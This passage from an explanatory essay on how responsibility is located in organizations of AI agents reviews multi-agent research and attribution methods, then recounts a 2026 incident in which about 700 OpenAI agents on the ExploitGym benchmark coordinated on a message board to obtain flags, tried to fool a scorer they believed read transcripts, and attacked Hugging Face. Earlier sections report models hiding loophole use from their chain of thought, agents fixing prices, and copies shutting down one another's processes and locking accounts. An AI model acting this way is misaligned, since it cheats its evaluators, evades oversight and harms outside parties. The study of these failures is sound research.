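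In news recommendation, single agents and organizations both scored 0.213 higher with Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.1, so the gap between them stayed at 0.142. An organization running Opus 4.5 did slightly better than a single agent running Opus 4.1, but worse than a single agent running Opus 4.5.

Neither the structure nor the model alone can explain these results. Opus 4.1 scored well by itself, and in two of the three settings the organizations scored almost as well as single agents once they ran Opus 4.5. One possible explanation is that Opus 4.1 has a disposition, such as going along with colleagues, that affects its work only in a group. The equation cannot confirm this, since the two models may differ in many ways, and it does not explain why the news task turned out differently.

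The consulting organizations were more ethical by the researchers' standard with Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.1, but they lost most of the advantage in business value that would lead a client to use one. They scored 0.550 higher than single agents on business value with Opus 4.1 and only 0.062 higher with Opus 4.5. Their average ethics scores were good, but on the requests about an auto plant in Detroit and about election sentiment, a few Opus 4.5 organizations still produced proposals with very low ethics scores.

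Shen and colleagues found a large gap with Sonnet 4, another Claude model, but no general gap with two models from OpenAI. Single agents running GPT-4.1 already wrote proposals with low ethics scores, so the organizations had less room to do worse, and the lack of a gap doesn't show that an organization behaves well. GPT-5-mini had trouble running an organization at all, and its agents often failed to send emails or format them correctly. When the researchers graded the GPT models against OpenAI's published rules, a gap appeared in only some scenarios.

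### Failures that look structural

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier catalogue of failures, put more weight on structure. The researchers studied seven popular frameworks for building groups of agents and found failure rates between 41% and about 87%. The conference version describes more than 1,600 annotated transcripts. The researchers derived their categories from a close reading of 150, on which the human annotators agreed strongly.

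"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups. Some concern the design of the system, such as an agent that ignores its instructions or keeps repeating a step. Others arise between agents, for example when one fails to ask for clarification. The rest concern checking, as when an agent stops too early or accepts a faulty result.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough and warned, in a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that even sophisticated individuals can fail badly in a flawed organization. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) adds that 79% of the observed failures came from problems with specification and coordination rather than model limits.

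But classifying a failure doesn't show what would have prevented it. If a manager agent leaves a requirement off a ticket, an annotator can fairly call this a coordination failure, yet a better model in the same role might have included the requirement, and a better coding agent might have asked about it. Shen and colleagues' results with Opus 4.5 show that a new model can remove most of a gap that appears only in organizations. Cemri and colleagues also studied systems running on models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so the failure rates they found are a poor guide to those of current systems.

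The categories also make some losses hard to count. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses them, puts withheld information at 0.8%, ignored input from another agent at 1.9%, and agents acting against their own stated reasoning at 13.2%. The first two figures don't show that lost considerations are rare, because if a requirement never reaches the ticket, the coder has neither withheld information nor ignored another agent. A count of failed tasks would also miss cases where a team completes its task but drops an ethical limit.

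One lapse can also make another worse, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for a single failure. The news team's failure needs more than one, because one agent wrote code that rewarded misinformation and the approval process did not catch it. The newer catalogue covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often groups make the same mistakes and recover.

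According to Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, Cemri and colleagues gained 15.6% by checking results against the high-level objective. The approvers in the news team, however, mostly ran existing tests, which could show that the program worked but not that it did what the client wanted.

The effect of structure itself is harder to measure. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report an objection by Ao and colleagues that most comparisons change the available information along with the structure. Extra tool calls or longer transcripts may improve the result regardless of which agent delegates to which. The objection may also apply to Shen and colleagues' study, because agents that exchange many emails produce more text to work from than one agent does. Shen and colleagues partly allowed for this in the software tasks by giving the single agent more iterations.

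Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to isolate the effect of structure by keeping the model, tools and prompt template the same. They compared five ways of coordinating agents on 100 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events. Some configurations seemed to perform differently, but no difference between any two remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. With only 100 questions, the study could have missed real differences. Still, the results suggest that the choice of structure may have a fairly small effect when the agents run one model with the same information.

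### How copies of one model differ from a crew

The sailors on the Palau had much of the same training, but their experience differed and they could make different mistakes. The AI agents in an organization are often copies of one network, so they start with the same dispositions. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a model's long-term knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the network, and that only training changes them. A copy that learns something during a job can therefore pass it on only through messages or files.

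This weakens checks that would work well among people. Suppose three independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing an error. The chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or about 3%. If the reviewers are instead three copies of one model that would overlook the error for the same reason, the chance stays close to 30%.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples of copies behaving alike. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 each created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked agents to each create something impressive, over half built a compiler or a program for rendering realistic light.

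The agents had the same model, similar instructions and the same starting point, which is probably enough to explain the 18 identical branch names without any agreement. Each agent may have had its own reason for the choice, or none, and the group as a whole need not have had a reason.

Uniformity among agents can do damage that none of them intends. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a computer system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Asking often would work for one agent if the others held back, but the copies had all reached the same solution.

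Other cases are harder to classify. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a market and told each to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny on a public list of offers. A shared disposition to avoid price wars might explain this, but so might the list, which let the agents see and respond to one another's prices. An experimenter would have to hide the list as well to separate the two explanations.

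Real communities of agents raise the same difficulty. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* found that agents settled on similar designs for their memory. The paper acknowledges that shared default settings may partly explain this, but notes that the agents were also debating alternatives. The debate suggests they were doing more than copying a template, although copies of one model might find the same arguments convincing.

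Agents running the same model can have different aims. Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon mistook one another's work for deliberate interference, and they shut down one another's processes and locked one another's accounts. The instructions created the conflict in every case, but how it ended depended heavily on the model. Nearly all runs with Mythos 5, a newer model, ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

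### Forty-five agents and a forum

In its 45-agent study, Anthropic asked copies of one model to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same prompt. The agents could coordinate on a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decisions. For comparison, Anthropic also assigned agents to work alone on separate parts of the code.

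Using the model Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of its findings were outside the parts of the code that the independent agents had been told to search. Within those parts, the two methods found flaws at a similar rate per unit of text processed. The totals are therefore weak evidence of whether coordination made the agents more efficient.

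The better evidence of coordination is that the agents, which started with identical instructions, built tools for themselves and specialized in different kinds of flaws. A shared disposition easily explains why copies do the same thing, but a division of labor is harder to explain. Chance differences between the agents may have started it, and the forum could then let each agent see what the others were doing.

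Anthropic also tested how much assigned roles matter by having groups of agents build an online fantasy game. Some groups were told only to form teams, some were given specific types of team, and some had a chief executive agent that assigned the others' work. The games were poor in all three cases, and the instructions made little difference, but the choice of model greatly affected how the agents worked. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but incorporated few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got their changes accepted.

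A newer model also helped with hidden profiles, decisions in which the facts favoring the best option are scattered among the group's members. Groups of four Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so dividing the facts still lowered accuracy with Mythos 5, but far less than with the other models.

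### Whether to make the agents or the system responsible

In *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that developers pay too much attention to the behavior of individual agents. They want guarantees of what they call agreement across the whole system, meaning that agents understand one another, produce coherent decisions and keep to human values. They recommend technical checks on the system, with AI moderators for routine work and human moderators for ethical dilemmas and exceptional cases.

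Their case rests on failures that a test of one agent would miss. Several self-driving cars may interpret the warning "slow down due to road conditions" in different but reasonable ways. Two planning agents may reach different results depending on which speaks first. An agent may also accept another's false statement and repeat it until it looks well supported. Shen and colleagues' experiments with Opus 4.1 support this argument, because the model behaved well alone but worse in an organization.

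The best counterargument comes from the same experiments, in which Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethics gap in consulting and sepsis treatment although nobody had redesigned the organizations. Developers might therefore get further by training individual agents to pass on requirements, ask about missing context and take a colleague's objection seriously. System-level rules also depend on the agents who carry them out. An added ethics reviewer, for example, is another agent and may be as deferential as the rest. A coherent plan can also reflect poor judgment, as when the loan consultants produced one after they stopped writing to the objectors.

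Hu and colleagues could accept all this and still insist on testing the whole system. An agent uses the skills that seem to matter most only when working with other agents, so testing it alone may not reveal whether it has them. In news recommendation, a developer who tested only single agents would have seen Opus 4.5 improve by 0.213 and might reasonably have approved it for use in a team, without learning that the team was still 0.142 behind.

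## Methods for finding where a decision's reason sits

Testing a whole organization of AI agents can show that it makes bad decisions without showing why. Suppose such an organization rejects a door lock manufacturer. A research agent reports that the firm failed a safety inspection, and an accounting agent reports that its prices are 20% over budget. A buying agent receives both reports and writes a rejection that mentions only the price. An investigator wants to know whether the price was really the reason, and whether to look for the reason in the buying agent, in the way reports reached it, or in the model the agents share.

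She can choose among several methods, which need different evidence and answer different questions:

| Method | What it takes in | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the agent | Its chain of thought, or its answer to a later question | The reason the agent gives |
| Tracing messages | Every message, and a record of who received it | The routes by which a claim could have reached the decision |
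| Replaying with changes | A system that can run again from a saved point | Whether the decision changes when something else does |
| Measuring joint information | Data from many steps or many runs | How much agents predict together that none predicts alone |
| Automated failure attribution | The transcript of a failed run | One responsible agent and one decisive step |

### Asking the agent

The investigator can read the buying agent's chain of thought or question the agent afterward. The chain of thought is usually better evidence, because the agent wrote it before deciding. A later answer may be only a plausible interpretation that an outsider could also produce from the transcript.

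Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tests whether models report what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The researchers also trained a model in environments with a loophole that earned high scores for wrong answers. It learned to use the loophole more than 99% of the time, but in most environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

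This is an experimental case of Davidson's problem. The hint changed the answer, but the chain of thought contained other considerations that fitted the answer equally well.

A test without planted hints produced very different rates. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then whether the second is south of the first. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong once, and some models did this with a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

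So Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually didn't mention a hint it had used, but it hardly ever contradicted itself on the paired questions. Those questions catch only a bias strong enough to produce incompatible answers. A hint can also influence a model without any extra reasoning about it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) supports this explanation. When a hint was too complicated to use without working through it, the models almost always did so in the chain of thought, where a reader could see it.

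An investigator can therefore expect a chain of thought to reveal a complicated plan more reliably than a simple influence, such as the majority's opinion. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

Even a faithful report covers only one agent's part. The buying agent may truthfully say that it rejected the firm because of its price. It cannot report that the accounting agent used last year's budget, or that a third agent had a strong reference for the firm and nobody to send it to, because its reasoning starts from the messages it received. To learn why it received only those messages, the investigator has to look at the messages themselves.

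### Tracing messages

To trace the inspection report, the investigator starts with the research agent's message. She finds every agent whose input included it, and then every later message that repeats or uses the claim.

Many systems record what agents write but not what they were given to read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI read the records of 220 failed runs and look for the step that caused each failure. It found the right step 17% of the time when it saw only the agents' outputs, and 30% when it also saw their inputs and a description of the system.

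*Mesh Memory Protocol* (Xu, 2026) describes a protocol in which each message lists the identifiers of the earlier messages it came from. An agent can then recognize when a claim that returns in new words is an echo of its own earlier statement. Without this record, the research agent might count another agent's restatement of the failed inspection report as independent confirmation. Xu works at SYM.BOT, which publishes the protocol, and the evidence comes from SYM.BOT's own deployments.

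A trace shows that a claim reached an agent, but not that the agent relied on it. The inspection report was in the buying agent's input. The agent may have weighed it, skipped it, or read it after already deciding to reject because of the price. The agent may also have misread the report, in which case the trace leads back to a correct source.

In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) try to distinguish a claim's source from how the receiver used it. A model first estimates which earlier steps each step depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs. For each step, it then examines up to two likely sources and chooses among nine descriptions of how the agent used them. These include faithful use, misinterpretation, adopting an unverified claim, passing on an existing error, and not using the source.

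In one example, the task was to find the two birthplaces of U.S. presidents that are farthest apart. A program correctly gave Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, which became the final answer. A map showing whose work each agent used would link the wrong answer to the program. Someone has to compare the two messages to see that the agent reading the result made the mistake.

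Guo and colleagues gave the map of dependencies to a model diagnosing failures. Adding the findings about use improved the model's accuracy in finding the decisive step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four datasets where they tried it. Checking more messages did not reliably help. On three datasets, checking only 13% to 23% of the possible connections worked as well as checking all of them, or better.

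A model still has to judge from the transcript whether an agent used a piece of information. If the inspection report swayed the buying agent but the agent never mentioned it, the auditor has little evidence of it, so tracing shares a weakness with asking. Tracing is stronger when it rules something out, because an agent that never received the inspection report, directly or through anyone else, cannot have acted on it.

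### Replaying with changes

If the investigator can rerun the organization from a saved point, she can test reliance more directly. She might remove the inspection report and see whether the buying agent still rejects the firm, which tests whether the decision depends on a particular claim. She might also replace the buying agent with one running another model, to test whether the decision depends on the model's dispositions, or change who receives which reports, to test whether it depends on the coordination structure. Shen and colleagues used these last two methods when they changed the model and the organization separately.

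A language model's output varies from run to run, so one replay is weak evidence. Suppose the original organization rejects the firm in 9 out of 10 runs, and the organization without the inspection report rejects it in 6 out of 10. If the report had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about 30% of the time. The investigator therefore needs many runs of both versions. A run that searches the web or writes to a live database may be impossible to repeat exactly.

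Rewiring is the hardest change to interpret because it usually alters several things at once. Even in their controlled experiment on prediction markets, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov let the total amount of computation vary, since some arrangements need more messages than others. They also looked beyond the overall score, which can be the same for groups with different strengths. Suppose half of a set of events happen. A group that always gives a probability of 50% is well calibrated but cannot tell the events apart, and its average squared error is 0.25. A group that always says 0% or 100% and is right three quarters of the time has the same error, even though it is overconfident and can often tell the events apart.

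Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted in advance how each of their five arrangements would affect these two kinds of error, and three of the five predictions got the direction right. Changing a group's arrangement may therefore change which errors it makes even when its score stays the same, although the evidence is weak.

Replay has so far improved only slightly on careful reading. When Chen and colleagues let their system rerun parts of the failed runs, its accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3% in finding the decisive step and from 65.9% to 66.7% in naming the agent. The system reran only the steps it had flagged when reading the transcript, so replay could correct a mistaken flag but was unlikely to reveal a cause missed in the reading.

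### When several causes would each have been enough

The simplest way to interpret a replay is the "but for" test, familiar from law. The inspection report caused the rejection if, but for the report, the organization would have accepted the firm. The test fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the firm is over budget and failed an inspection, and the buying agent would reject it for either reason alone. If the investigator removes only the inspection report, the agent still rejects the firm for its price, and if she removes only the accounting report, the agent still rejects it for the failed inspection. By this test neither report caused the rejection, although the agent would have accepted the firm if it had received neither.

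The same problem affects the idea that a structure holds a reason only if the act would change once the system stopped accepting the consideration. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern offered a solution in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They allow the investigator to change other things first, and then count how many changes she needs before the outcome depends on the factor in question. If the smallest number is k, the factor's degree of responsibility is

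1 / (k + 1).

In the example, the rejection depends on the inspection report once the investigator removes the accounting report. That is one change, so k is 1 and the inspection report's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The accounting report also gets 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the measure with an election in which eleven people vote. If the winner gets all eleven votes, a voter could change the result only if five others first switched sides, making it 6–5. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, any of the six majority voters could change the result alone, so for them k is 0 and the degree of responsibility is 1. The five who voted against the winner have a degree of responsibility of 0.

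These numbers measure how close each voter came to deciding the result, and they don't add up to a fixed total. In the 6–5 vote, each of the six majority voters has a full degree of responsibility, so their degrees add up to 6. In the 11–0 vote, the degrees add up to about 1.8. It would be a mistake to divide a penalty in proportion to them.

The result also depends on which factors the investigator includes. Suppose the eleven voters are AI agents, copies of one model that all vote yes because of a disposition they share. Replacing the model would change all eleven votes, and therefore the outcome, so the disposition has a degree of responsibility of 1, while each vote has only 1/6. An investigator who considers only the votes will conclude that responsibility was spread thinly across the group and miss the shared disposition.

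Finding the smallest k can take a lot of testing, because an investigator can keep or remove eleven messages in 2,048 combinations, and each combination needs several runs. Chockler and Halpern's measure also doesn't capture why anyone acted. An agent that voted yes because it misread the question has the same degree of responsibility, 1/6, as one that studied the evidence.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what an agent knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have none. If none of them knew who had the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, the buying agent could be fully responsible for a bad rejection but deserve little blame, because it could not have known that the inspection report was about another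 firm.

### Measuring joint information

A decision may also depend on a combination that tells an observer nothing when taken apart. Think of a staircase light with a switch at each end. Each switch can be in position 0 or 1, and the light is on when the positions differ. Now give one switch to each of two agents, and let each agent choose its position by tossing a fair coin:

| Agent A's bit | Agent B's bit | Output |
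|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

This rule is called exclusive-or. Someone who learns that A's bit is 1 has an even chance of guessing the output, because B's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true of someone who knows only B's bit. Someone who knows both bits knows the output.

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain how to divide the information that two sources give about an outcome:

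joint information = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either source, while synergistic information is available only from both together. Three simple rules for producing an output show the difference, with all amounts in bits:

| Rule | From A alone | From B alone | From both | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output copies A's bit; B's bit is unrelated | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to A |
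| A and B hold the same bit; output copies it | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| Output is the exclusive-or of two separate bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

An investigator who studied either agent's record alone would find no connection between that agent and the output. An investigator who could replay the decision would find the connection, because flipping either agent's bit always changes the output. The "but for" test works well here, and each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1. Measuring joint information is therefore most useful when an investigator has many records but cannot intervene.

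Christoph Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) uses this idea to test whether language models in a group coordinate or only act independently. Groups of ten agents play a guessing game. In each round, every agent names a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know the size of the group. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

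Agents that all behave alike do badly at this game. If the target is 63 and ten agents always name the same number as each other, the total is a multiple of ten, so it can't be 63. They may also all lower their guesses after being told "too high", overshoot, and then raise them again. To win, some agents have to adjust more than others, although they have no way to agree on who should.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a name, an occupation and personality traits. In the third, the agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

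One of the tests for synergy compares how well the whole group's error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses do:

score = information from the group's current error − sum of the information from each agent's guess.

A score above zero means the whole predicts its own future better than the sum of its parts does. The test is conservative because it subtracts information shared by all ten agents ten times, which can hide real synergy. A second test measured how much the guesses of each pair of agents jointly revealed about that pair's next guesses.

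Riedl found synergy in all three conditions with both tests, but the evidence comes from the groups taken together. On the first test, only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the usual 5% level, no more than chance would produce. When Riedl combined the results from all the groups, the probability of getting them without any synergy was below 10⁻¹⁶. An investigator can therefore use the test to support a claim about groups of this kind, but could hardly use it to determine whether one particular group had acted as more than the sum of its members.

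The three conditions had similar success rates, and neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself. Groups did better when they had both, which Riedl interprets to mean that members need to pursue the same goal while contributing different things. Only groups whose agents had been told to think about the others settled into stable coordination. Three other models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave broadly similar results, while groups using the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low.

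The agents' own explanations would have been a poor guide to this. One agent with a persona justified starting near the middle by citing its experience of corralling cattle. It had no such experience, although its persona description may well have influenced its guesses. The agents also could not have reported the synergy, because it exists only in how their guesses relate, and they never saw those guesses together.

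Riedl acknowledges that the study used a single task, and that tests on pairs will miss patterns involving more agents. In a follow-up, Riedl and Rosas explain that larger combinations are difficult to test because the number of terms in a full decomposition grows so fast that the calculation becomes impractical with six or more sources. They also accept that the theory does not determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, over what interval, or how to measure redundancy. An investigator has to choose a unit of analysis here too, and a different choice may give a different answer. The guessing-game results held with three different outcomes and two measures of redundancy.

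Riedl and Rosas extend the idea to people working with an AI system, who improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. If the AI's questions remind someone of a fact she already knew, Riedl and Rosas count this as synergy too, because the fact affected the outcome only through the interaction. That fits their definition, but one could still say that the knowledge was in her head all along. Synergy describes how an outcome depends on its sources, but it doesn't establish that the combination was anyone's reason. Even the staircase light has a full bit of synergy, and Riedl warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition.

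### Automated failure attribution

Reading transcripts takes a long time, so researchers have tried to get language models to do it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the task of identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure, and introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, experts marked one responsible agent and one decisive step. The three experts spent about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of the cases.

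They call a step decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. The earlier steps stay the same, and the later ones adjust to the correction. If several steps qualify, the earliest is considered the decisive one.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for these steps in three ways. It read the whole transcript at once, went through it one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly split the transcript in half and kept the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step was best for finding the decisive step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. Picking at random would have scored about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step.

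Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because an agent usually acts many times. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a method can choose the wrong step and still get the agent right. In the one system with enough failures to compare, the aggregate results of all three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A developer could use that to decide which agent to improve, even without trusting the diagnosis of any single run.

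Accuracy has since risen considerably. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps used the results of earlier ones. The model marks steps that may have gone wrong, traces their sources and effects, and chooses the decisive one. In one case, a web-browsing agent at step 12 retrieved a table of the most successful films. At step 16 another agent left *Demon Slayer* off its list, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. The map connects the three steps, and comparing the table with the list shows that the mistake happened at step 16.

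With GLM-5.2 as the underlying model, DeFA and the simple method of reading everything at once had these accuracies:

| Benchmark | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Reading all at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text cases | Reading all at once | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text cases | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The first two rows suggest that most of the progress on finding the step came from better methods, since a 2026 model that simply read the whole transcript still found it less than a fifth of the time. The higher scores on Who&When Pro call for some caution because its errors were deliberately inserted into the runs. This made the location of each error known, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and even the simple method found most of them.

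*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When among the methods it compares. Guo and colleagues tested their method on 1,228 failed runs, and it matched or beat seven alternatives at finding the step that caused the failure on every dataset. These comparisons used different models and competing methods, so they don't show which method is best overall.

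Deng and colleagues also have evidence that the diagnoses are useful. When they added DeFA's feedback to a system that turns past runs into written skills for agents, accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. But DeFA relies on a model to judge from the evidence whether correcting a step would have led to success, and does not rerun anything to check that judgment.

### Whether one agent has to be decisive

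All these accuracies measure agreement with a label, and the label depends on a rule for choosing among several possible culprits. Suppose the research agent confused the lock maker with another firm of the same name. A checking agent that was supposed to verify such reports approved this one, and the buying agent rejected a good supplier because of it. Correcting either the research agent or the checking agent would have prevented the rejection.

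Zhang and colleagues would name the research agent, because its error came first. Chen and colleagues would name the checking agent, because when a later agent is responsible for catching an error, they treat the failure as avoidable until that agent misses it. The two groups can agree on every fact in the transcript and still give different answers, because they disagree about whether to blame the agent that made the mistake or the one that should have caught it.

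A method can also improve its score by fitting the rule used to label the errors. *StepFinder* (2026) describes a system that adds a bonus for early steps, on the ground that later errors tend to follow from earlier ones, and tests it on Who&When, where the experts had to choose the earliest decisive error. A preference for early steps should help with such labels whether or not the first error was the most important one, so high accuracy on the benchmark cannot confirm that the earliest error is the right one to blame.

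*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rejects the assumption that each failure has one decisive step. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another might accept one that starts by writing code.

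This shows that a single label often hides reasonable disagreement, though the figures may overstate how much. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict expert and a lenient one could agree on the main mistake and still differ about many lesser ones. In and colleagues rank steps by how many experts marked them, which preserves whatever agreement exists. They also found that models from different developers together matched the experts' rankings better than one model asked several times, as one would expect if copies of a model tend to overlook the same things.

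Even if it ranks several steps, a method that can only return an agent and a step cannot show whether a decision came from an agent, the coordination structure or the shared model. The hiring committee that chose Birch over Ash failed because of how the files were divided, but such a method would still have to identify a member, perhaps the first to speak. If eleven copies of a model make the same error, the method will return whichever copy made it first, although any of the others would have done the same in its place.

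So naming one decisive agent assumes part of what is in dispute. This matters more to someone who wants to know why the organization acted as it did than to a developer who only wants somewhere to start repairing the system. Changing one agent's instructions may be enough for the developer, even if the fault was in how the agents were arranged. The method also starts from a failure, so it can't explain a decision that turned out well but was made for bad reasons.

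Researchers could test whether a method can identify causes other than individual agents, much as they plant errors in transcripts. They could remove a link between two agents, so that each does its job properly but the group still fails, or give every agent a model with a known bias. A method that correctly identified the missing link or the model as the cause would provide better evidence about where a reason sits than one that is very good at choosing among agents.

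## What investigators learned about the reasons of 1,200 agents

The incident of July 2026 is harder to explain than a transcript with a planted error, because nobody knew the cause in advance and the investigators could not rerun the agents. During a cybersecurity test, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another cheated together and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 29 that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, would assess the models' behavior. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI for six days. Their report is 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

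The investigators found no top-level agent, and the most common reason for joining the attack was something other than getting the answers to the test. Early accounts were simpler. One question in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) was whether "the top-level agent" knew about the hacking or had different values from its subagents. Fortune (2026) later reported that the agents were looking for the answers.

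### How the collective formed

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a string of data, called the flag, as proof. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into this way.

On the evening of July 8, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It left a message asking for ideas where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this message board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

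The coordinators appointed themselves. On the morning of July 9, an agent with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget introduced itself, and the founder sent it a file of notes. This agent became the board's main coordinator. It wrote that the agents should build a way to delegate, "not own everything", and sent out hundreds of assignments, which Greenblatt estimates were about 10% of all assignments sent while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. Of 30 runs the investigators sampled at random, 9 had received work from this coordinator, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

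The agents also developed rules for working together. They used HOLD to tell others to wait and VETO to block a proposal, and the "owner" of a shared item was the agent in charge of it. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. Another agent had a copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It looked up what the team had done before, announced a countdown and, when nobody objected, put its copy in place. The owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well when one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes on a riskier proposal, received none and went ahead.

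Nobody seems to have planned the Palau's new division of labor, but the board's main coordinator did think about how to divide the work, and complained of "too many duplicate efforts". Investigators can therefore read a motivating reason for part of the board's organization.

### A project built on a false belief

To say that an agent "believed" or "hoped" something here means that it wrote this in its chain of thought or messages and acted accordingly.

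Within hours, the agents had a way to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that got its flag in the wrong way. Much of the collective's later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to understand or fool this check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they had.

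The agents had some reason for this belief, because their instructions also warned that they would fail if they used another method. The belief was hard to correct because a run ended when the agent submitted its answer, so the agent could not normally return to tell the others its score. Unlike the Palau's team with its bad triangles, the agents had no sign that anything was wrong. Their agreement was weak evidence because they relied on the same paper and on one another.

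The false belief also made self-sacrifice seem like a small loss. Agents called any agent that had seen its flag "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to fail it whatever it did next. Some of the collective's experiments could ruin a volunteer's chance of completing its own task, and recruiters looked for agents that seemed to have little to lose. One poisoned agent hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational", although it had a very large budget left and could probably still have passed the test.

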